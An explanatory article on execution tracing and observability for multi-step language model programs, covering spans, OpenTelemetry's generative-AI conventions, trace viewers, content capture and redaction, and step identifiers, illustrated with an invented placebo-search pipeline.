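# Execution Tracing and Observability for Multi-Step Language Model Programs

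## Language model programs, steps and traces

Execution tracing means recording each operation a program performs as it runs, so that a person can later work out how it reached its result. Engineers developed the technique for large web services, where a single search query can set off work on thousands of machines. Since about 2022, developers have also applied it to language model programs, which combine several calls to a language model with ordinary code or with tools such as a search engine. Tracing is part of observability, the engineering field concerned with understanding a running system from the data it produces, mainly traces, logs and metrics.

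When a program makes dozens of model calls and its final answer is wrong, the answer alone gives little hint of which call went wrong. A record of every call might show this, but it is less clear how much such a record can explain and how far to trust the explanation.

### Programs and agents

Researchers have used several names for language model programs. In *Language Model Cascades* (2022), David Dohan and colleagues defined a "cascade" as a probabilistic program in which some of the variables are strings sampled from a language model. Their question-answering example defines a joint distribution over three variables (question, thought and answer). Each execution draws one sample from that distribution, so two executions on the same question can produce different answers. Cascades can also branch, loop and call themselves. *Prompting Is Programming* (2022) introduced the term "language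 model programming" for combining text prompts with scripting. *LangProBe* (2025), a benchmark, uses the term "language programs". Its examples include retrieval-augmented generation, where the program looks up documents before the model answers, and debates between several models.

*Code as Policies* (2022), a paper on controlling robots, uses "language model program" in another sense, to mean code that a model has written. This differs from software that calls models, which may well be written entirely by a person.

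Often a developer decides the order of the steps in advance. An agent is a language model program in which the model chooses the next step. For example, a coding agent might read a failing test, then choose between opening another file and editing the one it has. Some programs fall between the two. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) lists the developer, the end user and the model as possible designers of the steps, and notes that they can share the work, as when a developer writes a menu of sub-tasks and the model picks from it. In the paper's own programs, the developer designed most of the steps and left an occasional choice to the model.

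### A program that looks for a placebo

Suppose a medical reviewer uses a program to search a clinical trial's 40-paragraph paper for the placebo the trial used. This invented program closely follows one that *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) teaches readers to build. The Primer's program calls the model once per paragraph, in parallel, to ask whether the paragraph answers the question, and uses the probability the model gives to "Yes" as the paragraph's score. Ordinary code then sorts the paragraphs by score and keeps the top three, and one more model call answers the question from those. The placebo program adds to these steps a retry if the answer call fails, and a verifier, which is a final model call that judges whether the answer is correct.

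The program gives the wrong answer for one paper, in which the control group took a sugar pill. Paragraph 31 contains this fact, but it scores only 0.12 and misses the top three, so no later call receives it. The answer call times out. The program sends it again, and the second attempt returns "none". The verifier receives the same three paragraphs, finds nothing in them that contradicts "none", and approves the answer. The reviewer therefore receives "none" as an approved answer, even though the answer call and the verifier both produced reasonable outputs for the text they had.

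Real programs fail this way too. Reppert and colleagues started from a simpler pipeline that ranked a paper's paragraphs and passed only the best one to the answering model. It misclassified 14 trials, all of which used a placebo, and each time the ranking had missed the part of the paper that said so most clearly. In ten cases the chosen paragraph held no evidence of a placebo. In the other four it mentioned a placebo in passing, but the answering model did not conclude that the trial had used one. For one of those four, a trial of vitamin C, the chosen paragraph compared outcomes in "the vitamin c group and the placebo group", while the description of the placebo (dextrose in water) was elsewhere in the paper.

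In the example, a run is one execution of the program on one paper. A step is the unit of work that a trace treats as one event, such as a model call, a tool call or the piece of code that keeps the top three. The trace is the structured record of the run and consists of spans. Each span records one operation's name, identifier, start time, end time, status and, usually, the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. Steps and spans mostly match one to one. The retry is an exception, because answering is one step in the program's design but took two model calls. Google Cloud's *Traces and spans* explains that when a program repeats an operation, the trace may hold several spans with the same name, each with its own identifier.

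### How spans make a tree

The concept of a span comes from Google. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described a tracing system that had been in production for over two years. It credits three earlier research systems, Pinpoint, Magpie and X-Trace, with many of the same ideas. Dapper addressed a problem in web search, where a front-end server passes a query to hundreds of other servers, which may pass work on in turn. An engineer who sees only that the whole search was slow may not know which service caused the delay.

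One family of solutions recorded the messages between machines and used statistics to guess which belonged together. Dapper instead attached identifiers to the work itself. Every span in a trace carries the trace's identifier, its own span identifier, and the identifier of its parent. The span with no parent is the root. A tool can rebuild the tree from these identifiers alone, whatever order the entries arrive in, by starting at the root, finding every span whose parent is the root, and repeating the search for each of those spans. A few spans from the placebo run, with shortened identifiers, would look like this.

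| Span | Parent | Name | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | none | name the placebo | Unset |
| b1 | a1 | score the paragraphs | Unset |
| c31 | b1 | score paragraph 31 | Unset |
| b3 | a1 | answer from the three | Unset |
| d1 | b3 | model call | Error |
| d2 | b3 | model call | Unset |

The status values come from OpenTelemetry, today's common standard for such records. As OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains, "Unset" is the default and means that the operation finished without an error, while "Ok" means that a developer has explicitly marked the span as successful. Both values describe completion rather than the quality of the output. The call that gave paragraph 31 a hopeless score finished without an error, and so did the whole run.

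Drawn as a tree, with the less interesting scoring calls bunched together, the whole trace is:

```
name the placebo                             returned "none"
    score the paragraphs
        calls 1-8      paragraphs 1-8        0.01 to 0.35
        call 9         paragraph 9           0.83
        calls 10-13    paragraphs 10-13      0.02 to 0.41
        call 14        paragraph 14          0.77
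        calls 15-21    paragraphs 15-21      0.01 to 0.38
        call 22        paragraph 22          0.69
        calls 23-30    paragraphs 23-30      0.01 to 0.29
        call 31        paragraph 31          0.12
        calls 32-40    paragraphs 32-40      0.01 to 0.22
    keep the top three (code)                9, 14, 22
    answer from the three
        call 41        first attempt         timed out
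        call 42        second attempt        "none"
    verify the answer
        call 43        same three            approved
```

This trace has 48 spans, one for each of the 43 model calls, one for each of the four stages, and one for the run itself. Indentation shows which span started another, but not which span used another's output. For example, the answer stage depends entirely on the forty scores, but it is indented at the same level as the scoring stage.

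The hard part in practice is identifying the parent of each new span. Dapper does this with a trace context, a small set of identifiers attached to the thread handling a request. A deferred task keeps the context of whatever created it, and when one machine calls another, the identifiers are sent with the call. Nearly all of Google's programs used the same few libraries for threading, deferred tasks and remote calls, so the Dapper team could put the instrumentation there, in under 1,000 lines of C++, and most developers never had to think about it. Some 73 applications with unusual control flow still needed manual changes to pass the context along.

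A language model program can have the same problem inside a single process. If forty scoring calls are running at once, one shared record of the current span would be wrong most of the time. The usual fix in Python is a decorator, a line above a function's definition that wraps the function in extra code. In the teaching example from Third Bit's *Distributed Tracing*, the wrapper reads the current context, copies its trace identifier into a new span, and records the current span's identifier as the new span's parent. Langfuse (2024), which sells a tracing tool for language model applications, keeps its decorator's state in Python's context variables so that concurrent calls don't pick up each other's parents.

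Two of Dapper's design choices suit language model programs poorly. To protect privacy, Dapper logged the names of calls but not their contents, although developers could choose to add their own notes. Timings are enough to find a slow server, but they are nearly useless for the placebo run, whose error lies in what the paragraphs said and which of them the answer call received. A trace of a language model program therefore has to store at least some of the text, which raises the privacy problem again. Dapper also kept only a sample of requests. Its engineers found that one in thousands was enough for many purposes, which makes sense for studying patterns of delay, but someone asking why a particular paper got a particular answer needs the trace of that specific run.

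Dapper was internal to Google, and for years vendors elsewhere each had their own format. OpenTelemetry began in May 2019 as a merger of two earlier attempts at a standard, OpenTracing and Google's OpenCensus, so that a company could change its analysis tools without re-instrumenting its code. Ben Sigelman, Dapper's first author, was one of its creators. In May 2026 it reached the highest maturity level of its host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), and CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reported over 12,000 contributors. Its conventions for generative AI are newer, and the project still called them "emerging" at that point. AI coding agents already produce plenty of telemetry, which Adnan Rahic complained on CNCF's blog in October 2026 is a "wall of text", expensive to store and impossible to make sense of.

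### ICE, an early tool for language model programs

Ought, the lab that built the research assistant Elicit, released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) along with the *Primer* in October 2022. ICE is a Python library and trace viewer designed from the start for language model programs. Its vocabulary differs a little from what became usual. In ICE, a program is called a "recipe". An "agent" is close to the opposite of one that chooses its own next step, because it is a model or human that carries out one small task on request without knowing the recipe that the task belongs to.

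Developers can add ICE's decorator to any asynchronous function, meaning one that can pause for a reply while other work proceeds. The decorator records the function's inputs, including the prompt and the model's parameters, and its outputs. Developers can also record any intermediate value. ICE stores how the program assembled each prompt, so the viewer can colour the parts that came from variables and show the code that filled them in. For the placebo program, the colouring would distinguish the text of paragraph 31 from the fixed instructions.

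The viewer that Reppert and colleagues describe has three parts. An expandable tree lists the function calls in order of execution. A table, which the user can sort and filter, has one row per call along with any custom values. A detail pane shows the inputs, outputs and source code of the selected call. Someone debugging the placebo run might see in the tree that the answer call received paragraphs 9, 14 and 22, then sort all forty scoring calls in the table and open call 31 in the detail pane. The table spares the user from opening forty near-identical branches one at a time, and the tool's developers were planning for runs with thousands of calls.

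Ought's *Hello World*, the tutorial's first exercise, explains that ICE's automatic tracing skips ordinary synchronous functions, on the assumption that they are simple, fast and "not worth tracing". A short sorting function would therefore be left out of the trace. If it had a bug, such as putting the lowest scores first, the trace would still show the three chosen paragraphs as the return value of the surrounding function, but it would have no entry for the sorting. The developer would have to notice that the chosen paragraphs didn't match the scores.

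The approach caught on to some extent. *LangChain Visualizer* adapted ICE's viewer for LangChain, a popular library for building such programs. Development of ICE itself seems to have stopped. Its code last changed in April 2025, according to the Ecosyste.ms listing *Interactive Composition Explorer*.

### Monitoring and model internals

Tracing differs from monitoring, which tracks many runs at once through aggregate numbers. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* treats traces and metrics as separate signals. A trace follows a single operation through the system, while metrics summarize raw measurements as averages or histograms. Monitoring is better for noticing changes, such as the share of papers with the answer "none" doubling after somebody edited a prompt. It would reveal little about why the placebo run gave a wrong answer. A dashboard would show 43 calls, one timeout, a successful retry and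 an approval, and the only visible problem would be the timeout, which was unrelated to the wrong answer.

Other research studies a model's activations, the internal numerical values that a network computes on the way to each word. Reppert and colleagues contrast models that reason "end-to-end, with hidden latent state" with programs whose intermediate state is visible. A trace records only the visible state. It holds the prompt that contained paragraph 31 and the 0.12 that the model returned, but not how the model got from one to the other. The model may have put too much weight on the missing word "placebo", or something else in the paragraph may have misled it. Researchers who study activations try to answer such questions, but they need access to the model's internals, which a developer calling a commercial model over the internet rarely has.

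### What developers and auditors want

A developer reads the trace to find out which part of the program to fix. In the method Reppert and colleagues developed, the developer runs the program on papers with known answers, reads the traces of the failures to decide whether the selection or the answering went wrong, improves that part and runs everything again. For the placebo program, it takes a minute or two to find that the scoring is at fault and that rewriting the answer prompt would not help.

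An auditor, who may be a regulator, a client or a colleague from another department, asks different questions from a developer. According to TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a developer wants to trace a failure to a particular build of the software, while an auditor wants to know who authorised the agent to act, under what constraints, and whether those constraints held. OpenTelemetry's fields for AI agents serve developers better than auditors.

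Traces have been used for audits before. Google's engineers found an unplanned use for Dapper in checking whether applications used the required authentication and encryption, and whether systems with sensitive data were communicating with components they shouldn't. Sigelman and colleagues thought this gave more assurance than auditing the source code, which seems right, since source code shows only what a program could do. But Google's auditors were employees reading their own company's log. An outside auditor of the placebo program would also want evidence that the record includes all 43 calls and that nobody has edited call 31 since it was recorded.

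## What the record of a step should contain

The spans shown so far for the placebo run have an identifier, a parent, a name and a status. These fields are enough to draw the tree, but explaining the answer "none" also requires the text that each call received and returned. Spans should also record token counts, which help explain a sudden increase in the bill (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which providers measure text). They should include the model version too, because that is the first thing to check if the answers change while the code stays the same.

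The table below lists the fields that belong in the record of a step. The last column gives the requirement level for the same information in OpenTelemetry's draft conventions for generative AI. "Opt-in" means a tracing library leaves the field out unless the developer turns it on.

| Field | Question it answers | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Did the step have the information it needed? | Opt-in |
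| Output | What did the step pass on? | Opt-in |
| Model requested | Which model did the developer ask for? | Required if available |
| Model that responded | Which version actually replied? | Recommended |
| Sampling settings | How much could the output vary by chance? | Recommended |
| Prompt and code version | Which edit introduced the problem? | No field on model spans |
| Tool definitions | Which tools could the model have chosen? | Opt-in |
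| Tool arguments and results | What did the tool receive, and what came back? | Opt-in |
| State read and written | What did the step take from, or leave in, files and memory? | Retrieved documents only, opt-in |
| Errors | Did the operation fail, and how? | Required after an error |
| Timing | Where did the delay arise? | On every span |
| Tokens | What did the step cost? | Recommended |
| Approvals or blocks | Who or what allowed the action? | No field on tool spans |

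The recorded input must be the text the program sent, after it filled in the variables and cut anything too long. A template with a gap marked "paragraphs" would not show that paragraph 31 was missing. A copy made before the cut could be worse, because it might contain text the model never received. Even an exact copy of what the program sent may be incomplete, because the provider may add its own instructions before the model runs.

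The two model fields often differ because developers can request a model by a general name and the provider chooses which dated version responds. In OpenTelemetry's examples, the request is for "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". If the provider switches the general name to a newer version, the outputs change even though the developer's code and requests stay the same, and the developer can find the reason only in the name of the responding model.

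State is whatever a step reads or writes outside its prompt, such as a file, a database row or an agent's memory. Suppose a coding agent edits a configuration file early in a run and a test reads that file an hour later. The edit affects the test without any message passing between them, so a trace of the messages alone would not explain the result.

If a fact holds for the whole run, the tracer can record it once on the root span instead of copying it onto all 48 spans.

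| Field for the whole run | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Task as the user gave it | What was the program supposed to do? |
| Person or system that started the run | On whose behalf did it act? |
| Program version and configuration | Which build and settings were in use? |
| Starting state | Which version of the paper did it read? |
| Final output and status | What did the user receive, and did the run finish? |
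| Total time, tokens and cost | What did the run use up? |
| Capture settings | Which fields did the tracer omit, shorten or mask? |

The record should also include the capture settings, which are easy to forget. Without them, a reader can't tell whether an empty field means that the step had no input of that kind or that the input wasn't recorded.

### The answer call in full

Here is a full record for call 42 of the placebo run, the second attempt at the answer. Its contents are invented, like the rest of the example.

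```
span               d2, parent b3
operation          chat
instructions       Answer from the paragraphs. If they
                   name no placebo, reply "none".
question           What placebo did the trial use?
paragraph 9        Control patients attended the same
                   clinic visits as treated patients.
paragraph 14       A pharmacist assigned patients to the
                   treated or control group by lot.
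paragraph 22       Control patients reported fewer
                   headaches than treated patients.
output             "none"
stop reason        model finished
model requested    model-a
model responded    model-a-2026-10-01
temperature        0
output limit       50 tokens
prompt version     answer-prompt 7
code version       commit 3e91c
tools offered      no tools
tool calls         no calls
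state read         list of chosen paragraphs: 9, 14, 22
state written      answer = "none"
error              no error
start              10:42:31.2
end                10:42:32.1
tokens             94 in (0 from cache), 2 out
approval           not needed
```

All three paragraphs are about the control group, which may be why they scored well, but none includes what the patients in that group swallowed. The model was instructed to reply "none" in that case, and it did. To find out why the call received these paragraphs, a developer would start with the list under "state read".

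The record of the first attempt would have the same input and settings, a timeout under "error", and no output. It might have no token counts either, because a provider normally reports those with its reply.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

A tracing tool can compare calls to different providers only if the records use the same names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines names for model calls and tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating and invoking an agent. Every span has an operation name, taken from a standard list if one there fits. An ordinary model call is "chat" or "text_completion", a document search is "retrieval", a tool call is "execute_tool", and handing a task to an agent is "invoke_agent". The span's name combines the operation with its target, as in "chat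 gpt-4" or "execute_tool get_weather".

The only fields the conventions require on every model span are the operation name and the provider's name. The provider's name is a best guess, because many companies offer models through the same interface as OpenAI, and a library may be unable to detect which company is serving the request. Other fields are required only under certain conditions, such as an error type if the call failed or a random seed if the request included one. The conventions recommend recording temperature, output limits and token counts.

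A tool span should have the tool's name and, if available, an identifier for the call. Application code often runs the tools where automatic tracing cannot reach them, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add these spans by hand. An agent span can have the agent's name, version and conversation identifier. A retrieval span can hold the documents a search returned and their scores. Such a span would be a poor substitute for the forty scoring calls in the placebo program. If a search engine had picked the three paragraphs, the span would list paragraphs 9, 14 and 22, and paragraph 31 would not appear anywhere.

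OpenTelemetry's conventions make all the text in a record opt-in: instructions, inputs, outputs, tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tools. A library can therefore follow the conventions and still record call 42 without its paragraphs or its answer. OpenTelemetry leaves text out by default because it is expensive to store, regulations may restrict it, and the people who may see a system's timings are often not allowed to see its users' data. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed libraries to capture prompts by default if they offered a way to turn this off.

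Developers who do want the text can put it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release, or keep it in a separate store and put a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic. Earlier conventions recorded each message as a separate event. The database company Greptime (2026) explains that long conversations produced so many of these events that they were hard to search and match up.

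The conventions are still unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository still had no official release on August 21, according to Wang (2026), writing for the vendor TrueFoundry. On December 4, Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, found everything in it still marked "Development", which means that names can change. Some names already have changed. The count of tokens written to a provider's cache is "cache_creation" in the April text and "cache_write" in Holloran's code. OpenTelemetry also tells older libraries to keep emitting the old names by default until the user opts into the new ones. Two libraries in one program may then use different names for the same thing, and a search for one name will miss the calls recorded under the other.

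Traces can record different quantities under the same name. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes those served from a cache, while Anthropic's excludes them. If a prompt has 10,000 tokens and 9,800 come from the cache, tracing code that copies each provider's count directly will record 10,000 for OpenAI and 200 for Anthropic. Under the convention, the field should hold the total, so the tracing code has to add up Anthropic's separate counts.

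Under the convention, one span should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries. Holloran warns that if the span covers only the successful attempt, a refusal followed by a success looks like one fast call. But a single span around the whole operation can also hide the failed attempt. The placebo program resends the answer call from its own code, so it can record each attempt in its own span within the stage's span.

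### AgentTrace's three surfaces

Some researchers want an agent's record to cover more than model and tool calls. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that sorts an agent's events into three "surfaces".

- The operational surface covers the agent's own methods, with the start and end of each call, a summary of its arguments and result, and any error.
- The cognitive surface covers exchanges with the language model, including prompts, completions, plans and stated reasoning.
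- The contextual surface covers contact with the outside world, such as web requests, database queries and files.

All three kinds of event include a timestamp, the name of the surface, and the trace and span identifiers. In the placebo program, the text of call 42 would be cognitive, downloading the paper would be contextual, and the sorting function would be operational if it were a public method of the agent. Contextual events partly fill a gap in the first table, since they record at least some reads and writes of outside state. The package also traces the agent's ordinary code by default.

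The operational surface contains summaries instead of values. A summary such as "list of three strings" would not show which three paragraphs the sorting function returned. The cognitive surface mixes two kinds of evidence. The prompt is an instrumented record, meaning the runtime logged what it sent. A passage of reasoning is a declared record, meaning the model's own report about itself. The reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer, so a reader should be able to tell the two kinds of record apart.

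The wrapper in AlSayyad and colleagues' package can change what the agent receives, although they call the package non-intrusive because nobody has to edit the agent's code. If a method returns text with a marked reasoning passage, the wrapper logs the passage and passes on the answer without it. Any later step that would have read the reasoning therefore gets different input than it would without tracing. The paper reports no experiments, so the package's low overhead is a design goal rather than a measured result.

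### What Anthropic's trace export includes

Model providers have begun to supply traces. On October 14, 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta that sends traces to the customer's own observability tool. The beta covers requests to Claude models through Anthropic's interface and software libraries, as well as agents that Anthropic hosts. The traces follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and record each agent turn, model call and tool use with its latency, token counts and identifiers.

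Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), a guide for web agencies based on Anthropic's documentation, says that Claude's tracing also leaves out the text by default. Customers can change the setting from "Metadata only" to "Full content". Tracing on Anthropic's side includes only the tools that run on its servers, such as web search, while tracing through Anthropic's libraries includes only those that run on the customer's machines. A customer who turns on both gets a single trace with both kinds of tool.

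For the placebo program, the default export would show 43 model calls with their times and token counts, but none of the paragraphs or answers. The developer would also have to add a span for the code that keeps the top three, because the export would have no entry for code that is neither a model call nor a tool.

Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents on top of the coding tool Claude Code, has its own tracing. Its documentation lists spans for each turn, model request and tool call. A tool call has one child span for execution and another for time spent waiting for permission, so a reader can tell which of the two caused a delay. The traces include durations, model names and tool names by default, but not the content the agent reads and writes. Braintrust, a vendor whose product can receive these traces, lists separate switches for including user prompts, tool details and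 tool content.

The same documentation describes how to log whether each tool call was allowed or denied. Anthropic's page on Cowork, its agent for office work, further distinguishes actions the user approved from those that started automatically under existing permissions. An auditor would care about the difference because nobody reviewed the automatic actions individually. If one deployment serves many people, each event by default carries the identity of the service's own credential, so the developer has to add the name of the person the agent was working for.

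Records can also go missing without anyone noticing. If the agent can't reach the collecting server, by default it keeps running and drops the telemetry without an error message. It sends traces in batches every five seconds, so killing the process loses any that haven't been sent. Developers can turn on error reports and shorten the interval, but a missing span in such a trace is weak evidence that a step didn't happen. *AgentTrace* describes an approach that should work better, which is to write to a local file when the export fails.

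Anthropic made a different choice for its Office add-ins. It warns customers to treat the collecting server as holding prompts and document content, but leaves the assistant's response text out of the spans. A reader of call 42 would then see the three paragraphs but not the answer "none".

### The case for recording everything

The strongest reason to keep the text is that errors in these programs are usually there. OpenObserve, an observability vendor, says engineers can generally fix a slow database query without reading the rows, but usually can't understand a bad model response without the prompt and the completion. Storage vendors have an interest in saying this, but the placebo run supports the claim. An experiment covered in "Finding the step that caused a failure by reading the trace" measured how much missing inputs harm diagnosis.

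A developer also can't wait until something goes wrong to decide what to record. The reviewer may find out about the sugar pill weeks later. By then the provider may have retired the model, and even the same model can give a different output the second time, so the original response is lost unless someone saved it.

The privacy objection depends on what the program reads. The placebo program works on published papers, so a full trace exposes very little. If the same program read patients' notes, it would copy each note into the trace, where different people could see it. Holloran suspects that a company's tracing vendor often has looser access controls than the company's own database. If a patient asks the hospital to delete a note, somebody has to remember that the trace contains a copy.

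Cost depends on the shape of the program. The placebo run sends each paragraph once for scoring and the chosen three another three times (two attempts at the answer and one verification), so its full text would fit in well under a megabyte. An agent typically resends the whole conversation with every model call. If each turn adds k tokens, a run of n turns sends

k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2

input tokens in total. For 200 turns of 1,000 tokens each, that comes to 20.1 million tokens, or about 80 megabytes at four characters per token. The conversation itself has only 200,000 tokens, under one megabyte. So most of the expense comes from storing the same text again and again, and a tracer could avoid it by saving each message once and pointing to it.

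The best argument against recording everything seems to be the risk of leaking secrets. An agent may open a settings file that contains a password, or put an access key into a command. The trace then contains a copy, and someone who reads it may be able to get into another system with a single key. The contextual surface in *AgentTrace* includes the headers of web requests, which often carry such keys, and the paper describes no step for masking them.

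### Redaction, references, hashes and sampling

Redaction removes or masks sensitive text before the tracer writes it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can include redacted, size-limited content in its spans, but only for the classes of content the user has chosen. Redaction works best on text with a recognisable form, such as access keys, and less well on a sentence that identifies a patient without naming her.

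Masking removes the exact input from the trace, so nobody can re-run the step as it happened, and if the masked words caused the error, the trace no longer shows the cause. Consistent placeholders help a little. If every mention of one patient becomes "patient A", a reader can still see that the program confused her with patient B. Cutting inputs to fit a size limit can mislead developers. If the tracer cut call 42's input after paragraph 14, a developer might conclude that the model never received paragraph 22, so the record needs a mark at the cut.

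Storing content by reference means keeping the text in a separate store with its own access rules and putting a pointer to it on the span. An engineer can then study timings without permission to read patients' notes, and the hospital can delete one note without destroying the trace. Once the note is deleted, however, the pointer has no text to point to, and the step is as hard to explain as if nobody had recorded its text. OpenTelemetry's April text did not yet define a common format for these pointers, so one vendor's tool may be unable to follow another's. It also says that the code that uploads content should run even for spans the tracer will discard. That can leave text in the store with no span pointing to it, and whoever handles deletions has to find that text too.

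A hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and any change gives a different one. With hashes of the paragraphs, a developer could confirm that the verifier received the same three as call 42. If the original paper still exists, the developer could rebuild the prompt and check it against the hash. But a developer can't read the text from its hash, and two prompts that differ by one space have hashes that look as unrelated as those of two prompts on different subjects. The developer usually has no other copy of the model's output to check against its hash. Hashes also don't protect short texts well. Unless the developer mixes in a secret key, anyone with the hash can compute the hash of "none" and see whether it matches.

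Sampling, which Dapper used, preserves general patterns but discards almost every individual run. A tracer that selects runs when they start can use only a few facts, such as the operation, the provider and the model, which are the same for good and bad runs. A tracer that selects runs after they end can keep every run with an error. It would have kept the placebo run, but only because of an unrelated timeout in call 41. Without that timeout, the run would have shown no errors, and the tracer might have discarded it.

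Of the four, storing content by reference probably gives up the least, as long as the store keeps the text for longer than complaints take to arrive. Some operators also have legal duties about retention, which a later section covers. Storing by reference works well with redacting keys and passwords, since diagnosis rarely depends on their exact characters.

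## How to identify a step

A developer who reports the score of 0.12 for paragraph 31 as a bug needs to name the exact call that produced it. A week later, after editing the prompt, the developer will want to find the corresponding call in a new run. The identifiers that tracing tools generate automatically work well for the bug report but hardly help to match calls across runs.

### What counts as one step

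Suppose a coding agent's model responds once and requests three tool calls. One reads a file, one edits it, and one sends the shell a line that runs the tests and then commits the change, whatever the tests show. This could be anything from one step to five, depending on the unit. (A turn here means one response from the model plus the tool calls it requests.)

| Unit | Steps | What an evaluator can single out |
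|---|---|---|
| Turn | 1 | The whole exchange |
| Tool call | 3 | The edit, or the shell line |
| Model call or tool call | 4 | The model's decision, apart from what the tools did |
| The same, with each shell command separate | 5 | The commit, apart from the tests |

If the agent committed code that had just failed its tests, the evaluator would want to identify the commit as the mistake. If each turn counted as one step, the evaluator could only blame the whole exchange, including an edit that may have been a reasonable attempt.

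Some formats use large steps. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) is a log format for agents, meant for debugging, visualisation and model training, according to Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*. In NVIDIA's *Struct Atif Step*, one step can hold a message, the model's reasoning, a list of tool calls and their results. The exporter in NVIDIA's *Module atif* makes a "user" step from the start of a model call and an "agent" step from its end, then attaches the tool results to the agent step. It would combine the eight start and end events in the example above into two steps.

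Whether a tracer counts steps or tool calls can change which agent appears to do more work. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran five combinations of coding agent and model on the same 500 programming tasks. Codex with GPT-5.4 took a median of 24 steps per task, slightly fewer than the 27 for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, but it made a median of 41 tool calls to Claude Code's 25. A report that an agent failed at step 20 therefore means little unless the reader knows what the tracer counted.

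It seems best to record the smallest operations the runtime can observe and group them under parent spans, because a reader can merge small steps but can't split a large one. Evaluators should be able to attach judgements to these groups as well as to single operations. In the placebo run, one evaluator might blame call 31. Another might think the mistake was keeping only three paragraphs, and that judgement belongs on the parent span for the stage because none of the forty scoring calls is at fault.

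### Seven jobs for an identifier

People use "step ID" for several things that no single value can provide.

| Job | Identifier | Value for call 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Name this one event | Span identifier | d2 |
| Place it under a parent | Parent identifier | b3 |
| Put it in order | Start time | 10:42:31.2 |
| Group it with the rest of the run | Trace identifier | The same on all 48 spans |
| Group it with other runs in a conversation | Conversation identifier | None |
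| Match a tool request to its result | Tool-call identifier | None, as it used no tools |
| Name its role across runs | Logical step key | "answer" |

In OpenTelemetry, a trace identifier is 16 random bytes and a span identifier is 8. Because the identifiers are random, thousands of machines can create them without coordinating. Eight bytes allow 2^64 values, about 1.8 × 10^19, and the chance that at least two of n spans share an identifier is roughly n²/2 divided by 2^64. This chance is negligible for 48 spans but about 3% for a billion, so a large store should look spans up by trace and span identifier together.

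A random identifier can't be used to match steps between runs, because the answer call gets a new one in each run. The span's name doesn't help much either, because under OpenTelemetry's conventions all 43 model calls in the placebo run would be named "chat model-a".

A span has at most one parent, but the code that sorts the paragraphs and keeps the top three depends on forty earlier calls. OpenTelemetry's span links can connect one span to any number of others, in the same trace or a different one. OpenTelemetry recommends links rather than a parent for a step that combines the results of parallel work, because a parent usually starts before its child and ends after it, whereas the forty calls finish before the combining step starts. In the placebo run, the root span starts before the sorting and ends after it, so the sorting span could keep the root as its parent and add links to the forty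 calls.

A conversation identifier groups the messages in one exchange with a user. If the reviewer asked a follow-up question, the program would start a second run with a new trace identifier, and only the conversation identifier would connect the two runs. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, libraries should set this identifier when they have it readily available, so developers who manage the chat history themselves have to add it. The provider assigns a response identifier to each completion, which developers can use to ask the provider about that completion. Call 41 timed out, so it has no response identifier.

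Tool-call identifiers matter most when a model requests several calls at once. If it requests the weather in Paris and Rome, both calls go to the same tool, and the results can return in either order. Each request therefore includes an identifier, which the result message repeats. In OpenTelemetry's example, the identifier in the result message has a stray leading space, so an exact comparison would fail to match the two. NVIDIA's library has a check for such mismatches, which verifies that every result refers to an existing tool call.

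### Carrying identity between processes

Like Dapper, other tracing systems send their identifiers along with each call between machines. While every vendor had its own format, a trace broke wherever a request passed from one vendor's system to another's. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) standardised an HTTP header for it, "traceparent". Its value looks like this:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
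```

The four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the caller's span identifier, and a set of flags. The receiving service starts its own span with the caller's span as parent. If it calls another service, it passes on the same trace identifier and puts its own span identifier in the third part. The only flag defined so far indicates that the caller may have recorded its side of the request. A second header, "tracestate", can hold up to 32 entries in vendors' private formats.

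DZone's *Part 3*, a tutorial from October 2026, applies this to an agent that investigates a customer's account. The agent's requests pass through a gateway that checks permissions and then reach a server that runs the tools. The header links what would otherwise appear in the logs as four unrelated web requests into a single trace. If a lookup takes 12 seconds instead of 0.2, the developer can see from the trace whether the gateway or the tool server was slow.

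A service doesn't have to trust an identifier that arrives from outside. OpenTelemetry describes services that start a new trace at their boundary and link it to the caller's. The "traceparent" header also has no field for a conversation, a role or an attempt number, so a program has to send those some other way if the receiving service needs them.

### Messages between agents

Agents in a team may hand each other work through a queue or a shared chat, where there is no web request header to carry the trace context. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can put the context inside the message. The receiver restores the context and records how the two events relate. The paper's vocabulary has a type of span for each level of a team's work.

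| Span | Main identifiers |
|---|---|
| Session | Session identifier |
| Segment, a phase such as planning | Name and position in the run |
| Agent step | Agent identifier and that agent's own turn count |
| Send or receive | Both agents, the channel, an edge identifier, a message identifier and a hash of the text |
| Tool call | Tool name and call identifier |
| Model call | Provider, model and request identifier |

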